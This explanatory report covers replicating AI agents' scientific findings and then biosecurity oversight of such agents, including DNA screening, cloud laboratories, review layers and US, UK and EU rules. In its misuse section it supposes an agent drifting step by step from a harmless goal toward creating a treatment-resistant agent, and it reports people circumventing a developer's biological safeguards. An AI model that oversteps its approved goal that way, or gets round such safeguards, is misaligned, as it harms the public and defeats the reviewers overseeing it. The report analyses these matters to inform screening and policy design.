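A repeat with the same sample size as the original is often too small. Suppose the original yeast experiment just reached p = 0.05, and its estimate of the effect was exactly right. Random variation is equally likely to push the new estimate above or below the old one, and any lower estimate will miss the threshold. The repeat therefore has only about a 50 percent chance of success, even though the effect is real.

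A repeat needs a larger sample to have a better chance of reaching p < 0.05. A result with p = 0.05 lies 1.96 standard errors from zero, where the standard error is the typical size of the random error in an estimate. For a 90 percent chance of passing that point, the expected result has to be 1.28 standard errors further out, at 3.24. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so the sample has to grow by a factor of (3.24/1.96)², or about 2.7. If the original experiment had 12 cultures in each group, the repeat would need 33.

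| Original p-value | Chance that a repeat of the same size succeeds | Sample needed for 90 percent power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 50% | 2.7 times the original |
| 0.01 | 73% | 1.6 times |
| 0.005 | 80% | 1.3 times |
| 0.001 | 91% | About the same |

These figures are optimistic, because small studies that reach significance tend to exaggerate their effects. If the true effect is half the original estimate, the sample has to be another four times larger, so the 12 cultures become about 130. If the effect is 85 percent smaller, which was the median drop for positive effects in the cancer project, the repeat needs about 120 times the original sample. A laboratory might then do better to test whether the effect is large enough to matter, which takes far fewer samples.

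Power also determines how much a failed repeat should lower the odds that the effect is real. A failure at 50 percent power lowers them by only about half, compared with a drop to about a tenth at 90 percent power. An underpowered repeat can therefore use scarce laboratory time and reveal very little about whether the effect is real.

The laboratory should also set criteria for success beforehand, since the choice of criteria can greatly affect the conclusion. NIH's *R3PEATS* (2026), a proposal for a replication programme, would require such criteria for each experiment.

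### More ideas than laboratories can test

Agents have made this shortage of laboratory time worse. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, describes hypotheses as abundant and easy to produce, but tests as still slow and expensive. Many scientists already struggle to get enough time in the facilities they need. Automated laboratories could help, but they suit only some fields, cost a lot to build and are at an early stage.

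Suppose an agent proposes 50 hypotheses a week and a laboratory can test five. After a year, 2,340 hypotheses are waiting. Doubling the laboratory's capacity would still leave 2,080. More laboratories would help, but choosing which hypotheses to test will matter more. Every repeat also takes time that the laboratory could have spent on a new hypothesis.

Google DeepMind wants governments to invest in public laboratories and rent out bench space to researchers with computational predictions to test. It also wants shared automated facilities, since few institutions could afford their own. Although the company develops Co-Scientist and would benefit from public spending that makes agents more useful, the shortage of laboratory capacity is real.

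*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, also from Google DeepMind, proposes testing ideas in stages, first by computer, then in small experiments and finally at full scale. This saves money on bad ideas, but a small early experiment may eliminate a good one. An agent that sees only public data may also propose an experiment that a company has already tried and abandoned without publishing the results, so publishing negative results would free some laboratory time.

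### A rule for choosing what to check

King would rank published claims for retesting by importance, uncertainty and feasibility. A simple formula puts numbers on similar considerations:

priority = chance that the check changes the decision × cost of acting on a false result / cost of the check

The decision is what the laboratory will do next if it believes the result. For compound X, that might be to test forty related compounds for $20,000. If the finding has a 50 percent chance of being false, and an independent repeat would expose 80 percent of false findings, the repeat has a 40 percent chance of changing the decision. These figures, like the others in the table, are invented.

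| Proposed check | Chance that it changes the decision | Cost of acting on a false result | Cost of the check | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retest a drug in a second laboratory before a mouse study | 30% | $500,000 | $30,000 | 5 |
| Retest X with a new batch in a second laboratory | 40% | $20,000 | $2,000 | 4 |
| Retest X with the same batch and robot | 5% | $20,000 | $500 | 2 |
| Retest a surprising link between two genes that nobody plans to use | 70% | $1,000 | $5,000 | 0.14 |

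A priority above 1 means the check should save more than it costs, on average. The gene link is the finding most likely to be wrong, but its check comes last because little depends on it. The same-batch repeat is cheap enough to be worth running, though it gives less value for money than the independent repeat.

The formula counts every change of decision as an improvement, but a repeat can also lead a laboratory to abandon a real effect. With 90 percent power and a 50 percent chance that X works, this happens 5 percent of the time. If a real effect is worth $100,000, the expected loss is $5,000, which cancels most of the $8,000 the repeat should save. A larger repeat would reduce that loss, so valuable findings should get larger repeats as well as earlier ones.

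The inputs are guesses, and small changes can alter the order. If the chance for the drug were 20 percent instead of 30, its priority would drop to 3.3, below X's. The formula is therefore better at separating a 5 from a 0.14 than a 5 from a 4. It also needs to account for harm to patients, which may not be measurable in money.

An agent should not supply the estimates used to decide whether to check its own claim, because an agent that is too confident in its result will also underestimate the value of checking it. Zitnik and colleagues describe a division of labour in which scientists choose the experiments and AI records which hypothesis each result came from.

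### Who pays, and who gets the credit

Researchers have little reason to repeat other people's work. NIH (2026) blames academic culture and the high cost of well-designed studies with enough statistical power. Proposals to change this differ in who would pay and what the people repeating the experiments would gain.

Under the R3PEATS proposal, NIH would spend $161.7 million over five years, including $74.4 million on four replication centres. The centres would plan in the first year and start experiments in the second. Scientists outside the centres would suggest studies, and a committee of external experts would review the plans. New faculty could win awards that require their universities to provide support and reward rigour, for example in promotion decisions. Smaller grants would let other laboratories repeat a study and extend it. R3PEATS was still a proposal in May 2026, and the published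 outline mentions neither agents nor robots.

A smaller NIH scheme already pays contract research organisations, companies that run experiments for clients. NIH limits it to work that has high potential impact on public health and that one laboratory can finish in a year. *Indicators for the use of robotic labs in basic biomedical research* relays the cancer project's argument that such companies are skilled and independent, which reduces the risk of bias. However, the scheme supplements existing grants, and if grant holders put forward only findings they already trust, the success rate will be misleadingly high.

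NIH (2026) has also begun to award prizes for replication, both for ideas and for completed examples. A prize gives researchers credit, but only after someone else has paid for the experiments.

Journals could offer credit more widely. According to FASEB's *Washington Update*, a newsletter from a federation of biology societies, NIH director Jayanta Bhattacharya has proposed a journal for replications and null results and is interested in a repository of replication studies. Such a journal would give researchers a place for the many attempts they never publish, though it would not pay for the laboratory work. In *The Replication Engine*, Brodeur and Barbarioli imagine a verification badge for published computational findings that pass an automated check. The badge would suit an agent's data analysis, but for a wet-lab study it could verify only the code.

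AI companies have the money to repeat experiments and a strong interest in seeing their agents' results confirmed. Google DeepMind has set up a wet lab at the Francis Crick Institute in London and funds independent scientists to test hypotheses they develop with its agents. This adds capacity that public funders have not supplied, but a scientist who depends on the company for money and software is only partly independent of it. Companies could instead pay into a common fund and let an outside body choose the experiments, the laboratories and the date of publication.

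Roper and colleagues argue that automation avoids the career problem, but the people who run the robots and interpret their results still need promotions.

### The case against repeating everything

If the replication centres spent all $74.4 million on repeating experiments, they could cover about 1,400 papers in five years at the cancer project's cost per paper. Eve's team started with about nine times as many papers, 12,260, on breast cancer alone.

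Many findings don't need a formal repeat. Some are never used again, and others get an indirect test when someone builds on them. If several chemical relatives of X, all from separate batches, also slow yeast growth, an impurity in one batch is unlikely to explain the original result. Such experiments produce new knowledge too, but they are weaker tests when they fail, because the failure may have nothing to do with the original claim. Repeating an animal study also uses more animals, which is hard to justify if no decision depends on the answer.

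Kane and Kimmelman compare early cancer research to a diagnostic test that selects ideas for clinical trials. They think too many of the findings it selects don't hold up. A stricter test would pass fewer false findings but would probably reject more real ones. How strict it should be depends on the cost of the next step, so a finding that leads to a cheap experiment needs less checking than one that leads to a clinical trial.

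However, a laboratory that checks only its most important results will never learn how often the others are wrong. It could reserve some of its capacity for repeating results chosen at random. With forty such repeats, it could estimate to within about 15 percentage points the share of results that hold up, which would also improve the guesses that go into the ranking formula.

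## How is agents' choice of research screened for misuse?

Some experiments should not be repeated, because a successful repeat would confirm that a dangerous method works. Dual-use research is legitimate research whose results someone could also use to cause serious harm. The checks in earlier sections test only whether a claim is true, so a dual-use claim can pass all of them even if nobody should have investigated it.

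A human scientist choosing an experiment has usually had safety training and knows that colleagues would object to some ideas. An agent may rank its options only by how much it expects to learn or how much each one would improve a score, in which case it will not consider danger unless someone adds it as a criterion.

### How a harmless goal can drift

Suppose a laboratory asks an agent to find out why a treatment sometimes fails. The agent finds a pattern in existing data, then predicts which biological changes would make failure more common. The most direct test of that prediction is to make the changes, which could mean creating something the treatment cannot stop. Each step is a sensible test of the one before, even though nobody asked the agent to create such a thing.

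Reviewers can miss a gradual drift toward riskier experiments if they compare each plan only with the previous one. For example, if each experiment is 5 percent riskier than the last and reviewers stop only those that are at least 20 percent riskier, the risk doubles after 15 steps without any experiment being stopped. It is safer to compare each plan with the goal that people first approved, and to ask what someone could do with the result if the experiment worked.

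The main American rules are also based on outcomes. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) covers work that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of seven dangerous outcomes, so a project can fall under the policy even if nobody intended the result. Earlier US policies relied more on lists, and an AI agent could comply with those while its project became steadily riskier.

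### Six chances to stop a project

| Point of control | Who acts | What they see | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model safeguards | The AI developer | Requests and replies | Who is asking, and where the project is heading |
| Review of the agent's plan | The laboratory that uses the agent | The goal and the proposed experiments | Changes that the agent makes after approval |
| Cloud laboratory checks | The laboratory's operator | The customer, samples and protocol | The purpose of the work |
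| DNA synthesis screening | The DNA supplier | The customer and the sequence | Dangers that nobody has yet linked to a sequence |
| Institutional biosafety review | A committee of experts | A written proposal and regular updates | Decisions that the agent makes between reviews |
| Review before publication | Journal editors and reviewers | The finished paper | Work that nobody submits |

Safeguards built into the models are the first screen, but they can fail. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), Anthropic reported in September 2026 that people had circumvented its biological safeguards, including limits on where its models are available. The report described them as "working scientists" and did not claim that they meant harm. They may have done it partly because the safeguards obstruct ordinary research. To find weaknesses,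 OpenAI offers up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak of ChatGPT's biological safeguards.

A review of the agent's plan offers the best chance of noticing drift, because the reviewer can see the whole project. In the Chalmers yeast study, people reviewed the proposed experiments for safety. A program that checks volumes and plate layouts, like the one at Ginkgo's cloud laboratory, only checks whether a robot can carry out the design. Each approval should cover only one version of the plan. Software could compare the plan's hash with that of the approved version and send the plan to the robot only if they match. Routine settings such as well positions should then go in a separate file, so that small adjustments don't require a new review.

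An agent's account may place the order at a cloud laboratory, so the operator needs to know which person and institution are responsible for the account. The UK Government's July 2026 progress report, *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), warns that automated cloud laboratories shift the threat from physical security towards digital and hardware security. It adds that technology is advancing faster than policy, which leaves gaps in oversight.

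An agent can design a DNA sequence on a computer, but someone has to make the physical DNA. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) describes this step as the main chokepoint for intercepting misuse. A supplier verifies the customer and compares the order with a list of sequences linked to known dangers. That comparison becomes harder if AI designs a sequence unlike any on the list, and Mehta and Hopkins expect list-based screening to become outdated quickly. Tests of current software are more reassuring. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) reports tests of four recently updated tools on AI-designed sequences, in which two performed robustly and the other two improved after upgrades.

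NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, Google DeepMind's proof of concept for watermarking AI-designed proteins without impairing their function. Such a watermark could also help suppliers by showing where a design came from, but it wouldn't show what the protein does.

Institutional review is thorough but slow compared with an agent's work. Under the U.S. Government policy, committees must review approved high-risk projects at least once a year. OpenAI and Ginkgo's agent went through six rounds of experiments in six months. The policy partly compensates by requiring the lead scientist to evaluate the work continuously. If it may have become dangerous, the scientist must halt it immediately and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. But the scientist has to notice the danger first, and a robot may run several steps overnight. An agent's software should therefore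 pause automatically whenever a result or a new plan crosses a limit people set beforehand.

Review before publication happens too late to prevent the experiment, though editors can still ask authors to leave out hazardous detail. The policy only suggests that journals consider reviewing such papers more strictly.

### Ten harmful requests in a million

Screening is difficult because harmful projects are probably very rare. Suppose a model receives a million biology requests, 10 of them harmful, and a screen catches 95 percent of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. The screen will flag about 10,000 requests, of which 9 or 10 are harmful.

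Catching more of the harmful requests would hardly improve that ratio. For half of the alarms to be real, the screen could wrongly flag no more than about 1 in 100,000 harmless requests. Reviewing the 10,000 alarms at half an hour each would take an expert 5,000 hours, or almost three years of full-time work. Experts who see a thousand harmless requests for every harmful one might also start approving requests out of habit.

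Staged review reduces the number of requests that experts must check. In the table, a second automatic check looks at the whole project and the customer's history. It sends an expert 95 percent of the harmful requests that reach it and 2 percent of the harmless ones. The expert then stops 95 percent of the harmful requests they receive and mistakenly stops 5 percent of the harmless ones. All these rates are invented.

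| After this stage | Harmful requests still flagged | Harmless requests still flagged |
|---|---|---|
| First automatic screen | 9.5 | 10,000 |
| Second automatic check | 9.0 | 200 |
| Expert review | 8.6 | 10 |

The expert now has about 105 hours of work instead of 5,000, but the system stops 8.6 harmful requests on average, compared with 9.0 if the expert had seen every alarm.

Separate points of control have the opposite effect, because any one of them can stop a project. If a model developer and a DNA supplier each catch 80 percent of harmful projects independently, together they catch 96 percent. But if each also wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless projects, together they wrongly flag almost 2 percent.

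Agents also trigger more false alarms per project because they send so many requests. At a 1 percent false-alarm rate, an agent that sends 1,000 harmless requests would trigger about ten alarms, so nearly every honest project would come under suspicion. It makes more sense to combine the alarms and judge the project as a whole.

How much false alarms delay legitimate work depends on what happens after an alarm. If each of the 10,000 false alarms delayed a scientist by one day, the total delay would be about 40 working years. A quick second check before blocking any request would avoid most of that delay. If a request could lead to a catastrophe, a laboratory might accept the delay and block the request before checking it again.

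Tiered access can further reduce false alarms by giving verified scientists more freedom than anonymous users. Suppose that 900,000 of the million requests come from verified scientists and include one of the 10 harmful requests. A looser screen for this group catches 80 percent of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless ones. The other users get the original screen. Alarms fall from about 10,000 to 1,900, while the average number of harmful requests caught falls from 9.5 to 9.4. This works only if verified users are less likely to cause harm. The Anthropic case shows that scientists bypass safeguards too, so verified accounts still need monitoring.

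Nobody knows how many real requests are harmful or how many of those a screen misses, so testers have to plant harmful requests, just as researchers planted errors to test audit agents. A screen that catches all 20 planted requests could still miss up to 14 percent of similar ones, and real attempts at misuse may differ from the planted ones.

### What is binding in late 2026

RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* compares three ways to expand the screening of DNA orders: voluntary guidance, conditions on public research funding, and a legal mandate. So far, the UK has chosen voluntary guidance and the United States has chosen funding conditions. The EU is considering a legal mandate.

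| Rule | Whom it binds | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Federal Select Agent Program | Laboratories that work with certain dangerous agents and toxins | Binding, with legal penalties |
| US high-risk research policy, July 2026 | Researchers and institutions with federal life-science funding | Issued, with agencies' guidance due by mid-January 2027 |
| US DNA synthesis policy, November 2026 | Recipients of federal life-science funding, and suppliers that want to sell to them | Phasing in, with full force in October 2027 |
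| UK Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, Part 7 | Holders and users of the most dangerous pathogens and toxins | Binding law |
| UK DNA screening guidance, 2024 | Nobody | Voluntary |
| EU Biotech Act | Businesses that sell or make synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | Proposal, with adoption expected in 2027 |

Both new US policies follow from an executive order that President Trump signed on 5 May 2025. The order required officials to replace the 2024 rules on dual-use research and DNA synthesis. It also suspended federal funding for possible "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning research that makes a biological agent more dangerous by enhancing its properties.

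The July policy bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and sets up a review for borderline projects. The lead scientist first states in writing whether a proposal might qualify. If it might, a committee of at least five experts at the institution helps assess the risks and benefits. A single federal body, independent of the researchers, then makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days. It may also audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project does not qualify, which gives scientists a reason to be honest. An institution that violates the policy can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The suspension lasts until agencies have issued their guidance and the review system exists, so legitimate borderline projects have been waiting for more than a year and a half.

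An agent that works only on a computer is mostly outside these rules. The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even if it designs new biological agents, unless it involves a country or institution of concern. The rules apply once a proposal includes plans to make a dangerous design. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the policy alludes to the risks of AI but does not call for banning its use in hazardous projects. Reviewing all computational biology would burden much harmless work, but a hazardous design can spread as a file before any committee sees a proposal.

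The November policy turns DNA screening into a condition of federal funding. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, funded researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers (machines that make DNA inside a laboratory) from certified suppliers. The suppliers must:

- verify their customers
- screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested
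- report flagged orders
- keep records for at least eight years

New benchtop machines must refuse any job that approved screening software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

The US policy on synthetic DNA does not cover privately funded buyers. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) summarizes, in Chinese, comments that several biosecurity experts made to *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get the money for so much work in so little time. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy leaves out benchtop machines already in use. She also wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in a pandemic whatever its cause.

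The gap for privately funded research is substantial, since an estimated quarter of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. Many suppliers will probably screen all their customers anyway, because running two systems is awkward, but NTI stresses that nothing requires them to. A later administration could also revise the policy. Two bipartisan bills in Congress address screening, and NTI wants lawmakers to merge them into one that covers every supplier. The present Congress ends in January 2027, so the bills will probably have to be reintroduced.

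AI developers have fewer legal duties than DNA suppliers. Congress has passed no broad law on AI in biology, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the November policy puts its duties on suppliers and customers, not necessarily on the makers of AI models. The Belfer Center describes the safeguards on leading models as mostly voluntary. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter supporting compulsory DNA screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Leaders of American DNA companies also signed, which is more striking because their industry would bear most of the burden. Anthropic has separately proposed that governments require leading AI developers to test their models for catastrophic risks and answer to a public agency.

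The July policy has no separate rules for cloud laboratories. It counts companies as research institutions, so cloud laboratories with federal life-science funding must comply. Those without such funding are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures. This makes the National Science Foundation's new network of cloud laboratories easier to regulate than a private one, at least for biology research.

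The UK's screening guidance is voluntary, as a minister confirmed in February 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *Genetics*, 2026). According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, the guidance says that customers should declare any sequence of concern and explain why they need it, and that suppliers should verify the customer's identity for every order. The binding law, which Parallel Parliament's *Biological Weapons* (2026) cites, covers holding and using the most dangerous pathogens and toxins. The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026) reported in August that ministers were considering compulsory screening, but did not name its sources.

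The EU proposal is the broadest and would cover private as well as public buyers. Mehta and Hopkins report that it includes fines of up to 5 percent of a company's annual global revenue. They warn that strict rules can favour large suppliers, which can better afford to comply. Free software would help smaller suppliers, and *Closing the implementation gap* describes an open-source screening program from the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science.

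National rules can affect other countries. American buyers make about 30 to 40 percent of synthetic DNA purchases, but Mehta and Hopkins estimate that US requirements could plausibly reduce the risk from roughly half of global orders, because foreign suppliers want American customers. Their estimate is for rules that cover the whole US market, so the November policy will probably reach fewer orders.

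### How much risk do current models add?

The best direct evidence on novices is fairly reassuring. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks.

However, the trial could have missed a substantial effect. If the two groups were equal in size and AI had doubled the share of people who finished the tasks from 10 to 20 percent, a trial of this size would have had only about a 40 percent chance of finding a significant difference. Models have also improved a great deal since mid-2025. And the novices did the work by hand, so the trial did not test what happens when an agent directs robots or helps a trained biologist.

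Designs made on a computer may not work, which is another reason for calm. The Congressional Research Service notes that AI-designed DNA has to be made and tested before anyone knows what it does. But even a success rate of about one in ten, like that of OpenAI's protein designs, is useful to a laboratory that can test many designs, and cloud laboratories make such testing easier to buy.

The UK Government is more worried. Its progress report warns that AI, cheaper DNA synthesis and robotic laboratories give more people the skills and knowledge for high-risk research at low cost. The report covers accidental as well as hostile misuse, and an agent that drifts into hazardous work would be an example of accidental misuse. It does not measure how much the risk has grown.

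AI developers' own assessments fall between these views. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) treated that model as having reached the company's lower threshold, which concerns non-novel chemical and biological weapons. In November 2026, Anthropic judged that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher threshold, which concerns novel ones. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

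Anthropic has a commercial interest in finding its own models safe, so its treatment of Opus 5.5 is more persuasive than its verdict on Mythos 5.2, although it may have applied the lower threshold as a precaution. Neither judgment contradicts the trial by Hong and colleagues, which measured how much older models helped a typical novice. A developer has to worry about the most capable person who might misuse a new model, because AI could be dangerous in the hands of a few people even if it made very little difference to the average user.

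A more informative trial would use current models, include trained biologists as well as novices, and give some participants access to an agent that controls laboratory robots. The researchers could use harmless tasks that need similar skills, and an outside body could decide beforehand which results to publish.

### Open records and hazardous detail

Another laboratory needs the exact materials, settings and steps to repeat an experiment and check its result. If the experiment is hazardous, the same details would also help someone who wants to misuse the method. Removing them from the paper reduces that risk but makes the result harder to verify.

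Tiered access is a compromise between publishing everything and publishing nothing. A laboratory might divide the record like this:

| Who gets access | What they receive | What they can check |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | The general finding and a hash of the full record | Whether a record produced later is the original |
| Researchers with a verified identity and purpose | Data and code without the hazardous steps | The statistics and much of the analysis |
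| A few vetted reviewers at a secure site | The full record | Whether the evidence supports the conclusion |

Even the vetted reviewers may decide that repeating the experiment is too dangerous. The finding would then remain unconfirmed, and other researchers should treat it that way. A result fabricated by an agent would also be harder to expose, because so few people could check whether the data exist.

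A laboratory might call a method hazardous to hide weak results or protect commercially valuable ones. An outside body should therefore decide what to withhold, record its reasons and set a date to reconsider. Access rules should also be fair to scientists at small institutions, who may have a good reason to see a record but no security office to vouch for them.

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent to identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. It also wants access to remain cheap and easy for legitimate customers, and it doesn't want disclosures to reveal which suppliers might let a dangerous order through. Governments could publish the average test result for all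 suppliers and give each supplier's own score only to that supplier and its regulator. The public could then see whether screening was improving, but customers could not tell how well a particular supplier screened.

AI systems that check hazardous research need restrictions too. An audit agent with access to the full record should run inside the secure site, on a model that sends no data outside. The model's safeguards may stop it from reading the files it is supposed to check. The site would then need a model with looser safeguards, and should limit who can use it and log everything they ask.
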